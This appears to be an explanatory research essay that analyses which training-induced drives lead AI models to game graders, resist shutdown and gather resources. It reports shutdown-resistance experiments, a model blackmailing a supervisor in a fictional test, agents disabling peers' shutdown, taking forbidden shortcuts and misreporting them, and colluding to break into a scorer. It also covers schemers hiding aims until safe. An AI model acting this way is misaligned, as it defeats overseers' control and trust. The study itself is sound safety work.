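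Another commenter suggested that a model might cheat only when it can't succeed honestly, because cheating carries a risk of getting caught. METR's results on the longer tasks and Greenblatt's observations both fit this. But Greenblatt also found cheating much more common when a very hard task had no clean automatic grading. This counts against the idea that obvious signs of a score prompt cheating, unless the model expects a less obvious judge.

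Conversation raises a similar problem, because developers train models on graded conversations too. If signs of grading were enough to make models pursue reward by any means, one might expect them to try to manipulate the judge, for example with text that tricks it into giving full marks. A third commenter pointed out that nobody seems to have reported this. This may be because simple mannerisms already earn nearly all the available reward, or because the attacks are too hard to learn.

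*Chasing the Public Score* comes closer to isolating the effect of a score in realistic work. In its setup, users supervise a coding agent by repeatedly asking it to improve a score on a visible test file that also contains the answers. In a preliminary task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited those answers within ten rounds. An ordinary user can therefore create something close to a graded episode. It's less clear which drive the score brings out, because the user did ask for a higher number, and a model that took the request literally might also use the answers.

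### What would separate the hypotheses

If a single drive operates everywhere, grader approval is probably the best candidate. It could lead a model to break into a test, and also to do helpful work if the model expected helpfulness to score well, whereas a user-intent drive would not explain the break-in. When a model can't guess what a complicated rubric contains, doing what the user wants may be its safest way to a high score. Schoen suspects that laboratories use model graders to score the quality of software design. If so, graded training also produced Sol's good design advice, and no second drive is needed to explain it.

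If signs of grading switch on one drive, something else, such as a user-intent drive, has to direct the model's work when those signs are absent. This account more directly explains the contrast that nostalgebraist describes, but much of the evidence for grader approval can't be used to test it. For example, the rise in metagaming that OpenAI reported came from tests and games that are likely to look graded to a model.

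A kludge would explain the fixed mannerisms, the early stopping and the weak correlation between OpenAI's alignment evaluations, but it would less easily explain Sol's improvised exploits and the coding-style results for Redwood's test-editing models.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts if the experimenter changes one thing and keeps the task's length, difficulty and supervision the same.

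| Change | Grader approval everywhere | Grader approval switched on by signs of grading | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a visible score to an ordinary task | Pursues the score | Pursues the score | Changes only if it has a habit tied to such scores |
| Add a grader with an unfamiliar loophole | Looks for the loophole and uses it | Does the same if the grading is visible | Usually misses it |
| Convince the model that hidden graders of ordinary sessions prefer a certain style | Adopts the style | Changes little | Changes little |
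| Convince the model that nobody scores ordinary sessions | Becomes less reliably helpful | Stays as helpful | Stays as helpful |

Adding a score, as nostalgebraist did, can provide evidence against a kludge but can't distinguish a universal drive from a switched one. To tell those two apart, researchers need to change what the model believes about ordinary sessions. They could use the contrastive method with documents about hidden graders who score everyday work, then measure the grader gap on prompts that resemble benchmark problems and on others that resemble real users' messages. A universal drive should produce a substantial gap on both kinds of prompt, while a switched drive should produce one mainly on the benchmark-like prompts. With a kludge, any gap should vary with the kind of task, not with the signs of grading.

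The switch may respond to the model's beliefs rather than to how the prompt looks. If so, documents about hidden graders could turn it on everywhere, and a context-dependent drive would look universal. Researchers can avoid this by teaching the model that nobody scores ordinary sessions. A model that wanted only approval would then have nothing to gain from good work in those sessions, while a model with a separate user-intent drive would still have a reason to do it well. The researchers would have to judge the work without giving the model any sign that they were doing so.

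## Which of the four drives would lead to self-preservation and resource-gathering

An agent can have a reason to avoid a shutdown without valuing its own survival. It only needs an aim that a shutdown would set back, a way to prevent the shutdown, and a gain from preventing it that exceeds the cost. The net gain is

q·(V_on − V_off) − k

Here q is the chance that someone stops the agent. V_on and V_off are how well its aim is fulfilled if it continues and if it stops. The downside of preventing the stop, k, might be time taken from the task or the risk of a penalty. The formula applies only if prevention always works. If prevention only lowers the chance of a stop from g to f, then g − f replaces q.

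Even a positive gain isn't enough, because another action might do better. *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get you there but which you wouldn't buy if someone else sold one for $400. Similarly, an agent that can save its work or ask for more time may not need to block a shutdown. The agent also has to understand its situation. A model that doesn't know it is a program can't plan to avoid being switched off, although training could still reinforce habits that happen to keep it running.

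### The calculation for each drive

Suppose the chance of a stop is 10% and preventing it costs 0.05, on a scale where a finished task is worth 1.

| Drive | V_on − V_off | Gain from preventing the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion, aimed at the original request | 1 | 0.05 |
| User intent, when the user wants the stop | 0 | −0.05 |
| Grader approval, if a stopped episode scores 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
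| Grader approval, if a stopped episode scores as well as a finished one | 0 | −0.05 |
| Grader approval, if stopping scores 1 and carrying on scores 0 | −1 | −0.15 |
| Outcome, with 1,000 units at stake | 1,000 | 99.95 |

If the task includes every instruction so far, the first row becomes the same as the second. The rows for grader approval depend entirely on how developers score interrupted work. A coding task that gives 0 whenever the tests fail would also give 0 to an agent that stopped halfway when asked, so it would unintentionally reward resisting the request to stop.

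The figure for the outcome drive looks large partly because of the units. The size of the loss matters relative to the value given up to prevent it. With these values, preventing a stop is worthwhile for the task-completion drive once the chance of a stop exceeds 5%, and for the outcome drive once it exceeds one in 20,000. If the stop is certain, as in many shutdown experiments, the gain for task completion rises from 0.05 to 0.95.

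### Time horizon and scope

An outcome drive doesn't always have 1,000 units at stake. Suppose a model values each day of accurate accounts at 1, and the accounts go wrong as soon as the model stops.

| Aim | Loss from a stop | Gain from preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate accounts until the tests run in six hours | 0.25 | −0.025 |
| Accurate accounts for a day | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accurate accounts for a year | 365 | 36.45 |
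| The same, but a replacement takes over after a day | 1 | 0.05 |
| Accurate accounts for a year at 1,000 firms | 365,000 | 36,499.95 |

A long horizon gives a model much more reason to resist shutdown only if nobody else would carry on its work. If a model aims to keep a retailer's accounts accurate, the retailer would soon find another way to get that done. But a model with an aim its developers would reject couldn't expect its replacement to share that aim. An outcome drive that developers don't want therefore gives a model more reason to preserve itself than a benign one with the same horizon.

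High stakes can also make a model cautious. Suppose open resistance leads, with probability c, to a permanent shutdown. The gain for the drive with 1,000 units at stake is then

1,000·(q − c) − k

With the same q and k, resistance is worthwhile only if c is just under 10% or less. A model that is easy to catch would do better to comply and wait. Carlsmith similarly suggests in *Why focus on schemers in particular*, part of his *Scheming AIs* report, that schemers might avoid any misbehaviour until they are extremely confident of getting away with it. Compliance by a weak or closely watched model is therefore poor evidence against an outcome drive.

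A similar formula applies to resources. If more money or computing power would raise the chance of success by Δp, and success is worth V, acquiring it is worthwhile when

Δp·V > k

A model that is already 99% sure of finishing a task worth 1 can gain at most 0.01 from extra resources, so gathering them at a cost of 0.05 isn't worthwhile. The same one-percentage-point improvement is worth 10 to a model with 1,000 units at stake. Carlsmith draws the same contrast between making as many paperclips as possible across all time and space and making three to five before five o'clock today. He adds that even a modest goal could lead to a power grab under intense enough optimisation, for example if a model used huge amounts of computing power to keep rechecking one mathematics problem. In the formula, this happens when k is close to zero.

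### What a request to stop changes

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a general result of this kind, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and then criticises. An agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley makes five fairly standard assumptions about how the agent chooses, such as that its preferences don't form a cycle. He also assumes that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. An agent that prefers the outcomes it expects if the button stays unpressed will then reliably prevent the press, and one with the opposite preference will press the button. The assumption about interference in effect sets k to zero, so only the sign of V_on − V_off matters.

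Thorstad objects that this leaves out the request to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. A request can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may do harm, which lowers V_on. And an agent that cares about people's wishes prefers obeying a request to defying it, so it now has a reason not to interfere.

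Both effects should be strong for a user-intent drive, but weaker for drives towards approval or accurate accounts, which don't value people's wishes for their own sake. Thorstad's reply is therefore most convincing if training has instilled some concern for what people want. He says that arguments for catastrophic risk need to defend the assumption that it hasn't, though he doesn't claim to show that it has.

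Even a user-intent drive can lead a model to override a request to stop if the model trusts its own judgement too much. Suppose carrying on has a value of 1 if the user would later be glad of it and −1 otherwise, while stopping has a value of 0. If the model believes the user would be glad with probability b, then V_on − V_off is 2b − 1. If there is a 10% chance of a stop and preventing it reduces the total value by 0.05, prevention is worthwhile once b exceeds 75%. If the stop is certain, the threshold falls to 52.5%. A request to stop should lower b considerably, but a model that thinks the user is confused might not lower it enough.

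Whether the model resists a shutdown also depends on who wants it. If a cloud provider is about to shut down a machine running the user's work, preventing this serves the user, and the gain is the same 0.05 as for task completion. The model might also resist a developer who wants to withdraw it when its users like it. The drive would make the model defer to its developer only if the developer's wishes counted too.

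Training may include too few requests to stop to determine how a model responds to them. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have analysed an extreme version of this, in which an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave optimally in training. In a new situation where one option ends the run and many others continue it, most of those functions would lead the agent to continue. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible, because models generalise from similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal albino snakes. If training instils any of the four drives, that drive would also guide the model in new situations, so its response to shutdown would not be random.

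Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in the time they had, while choosing the game's length almost at random. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities, since such an agent would still choose at random if the longer game offered vastly more coins. Developers could therefore weaken the incentive to resist shutdown, but perhaps only by giving up some of a persistent agent's usefulness.

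### How far a drive for approval would go

A model that wants reward for the current episode has a reason to take control of whatever assigns the reward, because it could then give itself the maximum. Carlsmith expects such a model to do this if it gets the chance. But he thinks it would be less dangerous than a schemer, because power is useful to it only if it brings reward before the episode ends. For example, if no AI system could seize power for at least six months, a reward-seeker with shorter episodes would have no reason to help prepare a takeover. It would have a reason to report other systems if it learned they were preparing one and could earn reward by reporting them.

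The same short horizon makes such a model easier to test. Developers could honestly offer it control over its reward in a sealed environment and see whether it accepts, though the test works only if the model believes the offer. Carlsmith expects a reward-seeker to accept because reward is its only goal, whereas a schemer might refuse in order to protect a larger plan.

These limits depend on how long the model takes its episode to be. Redwood Research contrasts a model that is rewarded after building a single training environment, and so is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone, with one that treats its whole deployment as one episode. Developers could also extend the horizon by accident. If they sometimes edit old scores, training may favour a model that tries to keep its score in the database high. Carlsmith points out that protecting that score could require power indefinitely.

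A model's aim could also be narrower than the episode. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, training reinforces the action at time t in proportion to its return,

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

where each r is a reward and γ reduces the weight of later ones. Redwood Research describes a model that cares only about the return on its current action. If a single reward arrives at the end and γ is 1, every action has the same return, so this model works just as well as one that cares about the whole episode. But it could hardly seize power in one action, and its later actions might have no reason to reward the earlier ones for helping. Redwood takes only limited comfort from this. Once some actions controlled the reward, sharing it would cost them almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to return favours could be enough for cooperation.

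Some aims close to grader approval are more worrying. Redwood describes a model that wants to be the one doing the work after training, whatever its score. This model would get nothing it wants if it were replaced, so it would sacrifice reward to avoid replacement and would hide its aim in an honest test. Developers who remove every model that openly seeks reward might be left with this kind. Redwood also suspects that a model that desires reward but also has a small long-term aim might come to favour that aim after reflection.

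*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that would have no reason to seek power in the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator and seeks only reward from the current episode. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave, so the agent has received all of that reward before anything it told the operator can affect the outside world.

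Cohen and colleagues prove only that the agent eventually becomes unambitious, with a probability that can be made as high as desired. They offer only informal reasons for expecting it to be safe early on. The agent has to learn a model of its surroundings in which outside events after the episode don't affect its reward. To get this result, they penalise models that use more memory, and assume that any accurate model which wrongly makes outside events matter needs more memory than the true model. The algorithm would also need far too much computing power to run.

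The design also doesn't remove every convergent subgoal. If the operator leaves early, the agent gets no more reward for that episode, so by the shutdown formula it may have a reason to persuade the operator to stay. It also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider whether it might threaten the operator, though they think it couldn't make a credible threat. The argument depends on the agent being unable to act on the outside world while it is still earning reward, which isn't true of a language-model agent with internet access.

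### When serving the user calls for resources

An agent that refused to gather any resources would be of little use. *Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022) argues that people want a capable system to pursue subgoals that are useful for many tasks. For example, an AI system that can earn money by itself is more useful than one that can't. On this view, developers need to direct the pursuit of power rather than prevent it.

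A commenter on the post replies that a task may need some resources without needing every resource that would help. Designing advanced technology takes experiments and computing power. Stopping people from interfering might further raise the chance of success, but the people who set the task wouldn't want that. An agent with a user-intent drive would make this distinction, because it would count the user's objections against a plan. The retailer's agent might ask for access to the shop's logs, but it wouldn't take over the owner's other computers to make the repair slightly more certain.

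How many resources a model driven by user intent gathers depends on what the user wants. If a shop owner asked it to make the shop the largest in the country, it would have a reason to acquire money, suppliers and computing power, and to keep itself running. It would still stop when the owner asked. tailcalled similarly argues in the comments that a system could build powerful infrastructure and remain correctable by never using it against the people it serves. However, competitors and the public would have no such protection if their interests conflicted with the owner's. The resources would also remain if a later model with a different drive took over the work.

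### Models told that they will be shut down

In the best-known experiments on shutdown, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned the models that requesting the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

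Reports differ on how Grok 4 responded to the strictest prompt, which told it that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad gives a shutdown resistance rate of 2%, while Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting raised resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade tested the instruction both in the user's message and in the system prompt, the general instructions that precede it, so the instruction may have been in a different place for each figure. Palisade considers ambiguous instructions and survival behaviour possible causes but says they can't be the whole explanation.

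Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect mathematics problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end, but the third problem came with a shutdown warning. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
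| Told in advance that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The other 93% in the first version included more than sabotage, because the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, such as looking at files or submitting answers early. When the model didn't comply, its reasoning was generally that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs.

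The last two rows of the table best distinguish the drives. Once a model has submitted its answers, a shutdown doesn't affect whether it completes that task. A shutdown could still greatly hinder a long-term outcome the model is pursuing, and replacement by a newer model would hinder it more. Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs makes a rate above about 0.3% unlikely in that setting. The results are therefore evidence against an outcome drive strong enough to make the model resist openly, but not against an outcome drive in a model that complies because it expects to get caught.

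A drive for grader approval could also explain some of the behaviour. In 33% of the runs where the model failed to comply, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Fewer failures remained after a warning, and the share among them was 89%. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice says that taking the key will end the game. A player might well assume that getting round this obstacle is the puzzle. A model trained on many puzzles could likewise treat getting round the shutdown as the way to earn a high score.

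Commenters on the post disagree about whether this is reassuring. One argues that the models avoided shutdown because it would prevent them from finishing the task, which is the usual logic of instrumental convergence. Clearer instructions outweighed that reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an instruction for every case. A researcher replies that he calls this narrow instrumental convergence, because the goal came from the prompt. He worries more about a goal that a model carries from one session to the next, which instructions might not override.

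The commenter thinks that difference matters less, because a model could work out in each new session that staying in operation is useful. On this view, a task-completion drive would produce the risk even without a lasting outcome drive. But the researcher's distinction still affects what developers can do. They can tell a model with a task-completion drive that permission to stop is part of every task. Telling this to a model with an outcome drive gives it no reason to want its goal less.

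BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week replication that also used Google DeepMind's clearer instructions. The author concludes that apparent alignment failures can have mundane causes. The replication didn't test other ways of shutting a model down or adversarial users, so it leaves open whether resistance would return if the shutdown looked like a system fault or the task put the model under more pressure.

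### Resistance without a task to finish

Other experiments are harder to explain by unfinished work. Anthropic gave fictional emails to Claude 4 showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. As Thorstad recounts, the model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a post on LessWrong, notes that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only threat to them was replacement, and that explicit warnings didn't reliably prevent it. A drive to complete the assigned task would not predict this unless the model assumed its role included a continuing task.

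More recent work suggests that prompt wording strongly affects self-preservation. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that models almost never schemed or committed sabotage to preserve themselves when their prompts didn't stress the importance of achieving their goals. The team also found that businesses almost never use such language in real prompts. This fits a task-completion drive, since a model would appear to lose more by being stopped when its prompt emphasises the goal.

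However, models have also protected other models. Researchers from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a positive history. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that their prompts didn't stress the importance of completing tasks. The formula for self-preservation explains this behaviour only if the other model's survival helps with the first model's aim. The first model may prefer outcomes in which its peers survive, or it may be imitating loyalty from stories and human conversation. To tell whether a drive lies behind this behaviour, researchers would need to test shutdowns that conflict with several different aims.

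### Shortcuts in office work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on more ordinary jobs with fewer dramatic cues. In one job, an agent had to preserve a training run before a cost-control system ended it, and in another it had to cover a budget shortfall. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the cost control or taking credits from another team. The researchers checked the state of the simulated system to decide whether an agent had taken the shortcut, then adjusted two cases by hand.

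Agents took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, with 210 runs for each version.

| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Official route blocked | 17.6% |
| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
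| Shortcut permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but no longer useful | 0.5% |
| Success described as critical | 1.9% |

The pattern broadly fits the conditions for a convergent subgoal. While the official route is open, an agent can reach its goal without the shortcut, so the shortcut adds little. Blocking the route makes the shortcut much more valuable, and if the shortcut stops being useful, the agent has almost no reason to take it. In 74 of the 83 deliberate shortcuts confirmed by transcript review, the agent had tried the official route first. We would expect this from an agent that uses the shortcut as a means to its goal, rather than one with a general appetite for credits or computing time.

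The agents' behaviour on the blocked budget task also suggests what they were aiming for. GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later, which fits a drive to reach the stated objective. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished, which is closer to what a manager would want. Some agents also misreported their actions, for example by saying that finance had approved an unauthorised transfer, which would make sense if they were aiming to look successful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users.

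In a follow-up on blocked tasks, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that the official route was blocked. The second result matches ImpossibleBench, where some models cheated much less once they had an accepted way to say that the task was impossible. Giving an agent an acceptable way to stop raises V_off, which weakens the incentive without changing the drive.

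### Whether reinforcement learning increases these tendencies

In theory, training on reward could make models more inclined to pursue convergent subgoals, because it makes them better at reaching goals. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues examined whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue these subgoals. They built InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and strategically appearing aligned.

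*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these scenarios to follow a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model through its training. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

| Stage | Scenarios with the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating example responses | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse responses | 38.2% |
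| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning therefore ended with less of this behaviour than it started with. A larger Olmo 3 model showed a similar fall, from 35.5% after the imitation stage to 22.4% at the end. The early rise is less certain. Most of it came before reinforcement learning, and the peak at step 200 stands out from the rates at step 175 (34.2%) and step 275 (38.2%). With only 76 scenarios, chance could produce such a peak. A second judge agreed with GPT-4o on 55% of the responses at that step, compared with 88% for the final model.

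Alparslan and colleagues suggest that producing correct answers to mathematics and programming problems gives a model little incentive to gather resources or preserve itself. The formula supports this, because a model working on a short problem gains nothing by preventing anyone from stopping it and usually has no way to do so. But the evaluation measured what the model wrote about imagined scenarios, not what it did. It also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which could lower the later rates if the model had learned to reason for longer before answering. Olmo's training contained much less long agentic work than some newer mixtures do, so the result is a poor guide to models that spend hours pursuing a goal.

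### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how far agents can go in pursuit of a test result. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a multi-day attack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that many of the messages were about tricking the automated scorer to pass seemingly impossible cybersecurity challenges. The investigators concluded that the attack grew out of these attempts and seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked.

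An aim limited to the current test would be enough to explain such an intrusion. Suppose a challenge is impossible to pass honestly, and knowing how the scorer works would raise an agent's chance of passing from zero to 30%. If a pass is worth 1 and the intrusion subtracts 0.05, the agent gains 0.25 on average, without any plan to survive past the test or keep what it has taken. An agent that aims only at its score gives no weight to the harm to Hugging Face. The sealed room in Cohen and colleagues' design is meant to remove this opportunity.

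The agents' interest in the scorer fits grader approval better than task completion, since tricking a scorer doesn't solve the challenge. It is less clear how much we can infer from the incident about any one model. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation*, a summary of the findings, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model nostalgebraist had in mind when contrasting the break-in with his own experience. Almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, and the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration related to the attack. OpenAI has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but the investigation did not cover this.

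The cooperation is a problem for the argument that short episodes keep reward-seekers safe. An agent that cared only about its own score would have a reason to read the message board, but writing for others would take time from its own challenge. Writing could still raise its score if it brought useful replies before the agent's test ended. Otherwise, the agents may have cared about the group's success, or training may have taught them a general habit of sharing what they found. Researchers could test these explanations with a message board whose other users can't reply until after the test. If agents still spent time helping others, a drive for their own score alone would not explain it, and the length of a single episode would be a poor guide to how far their plans could extend.
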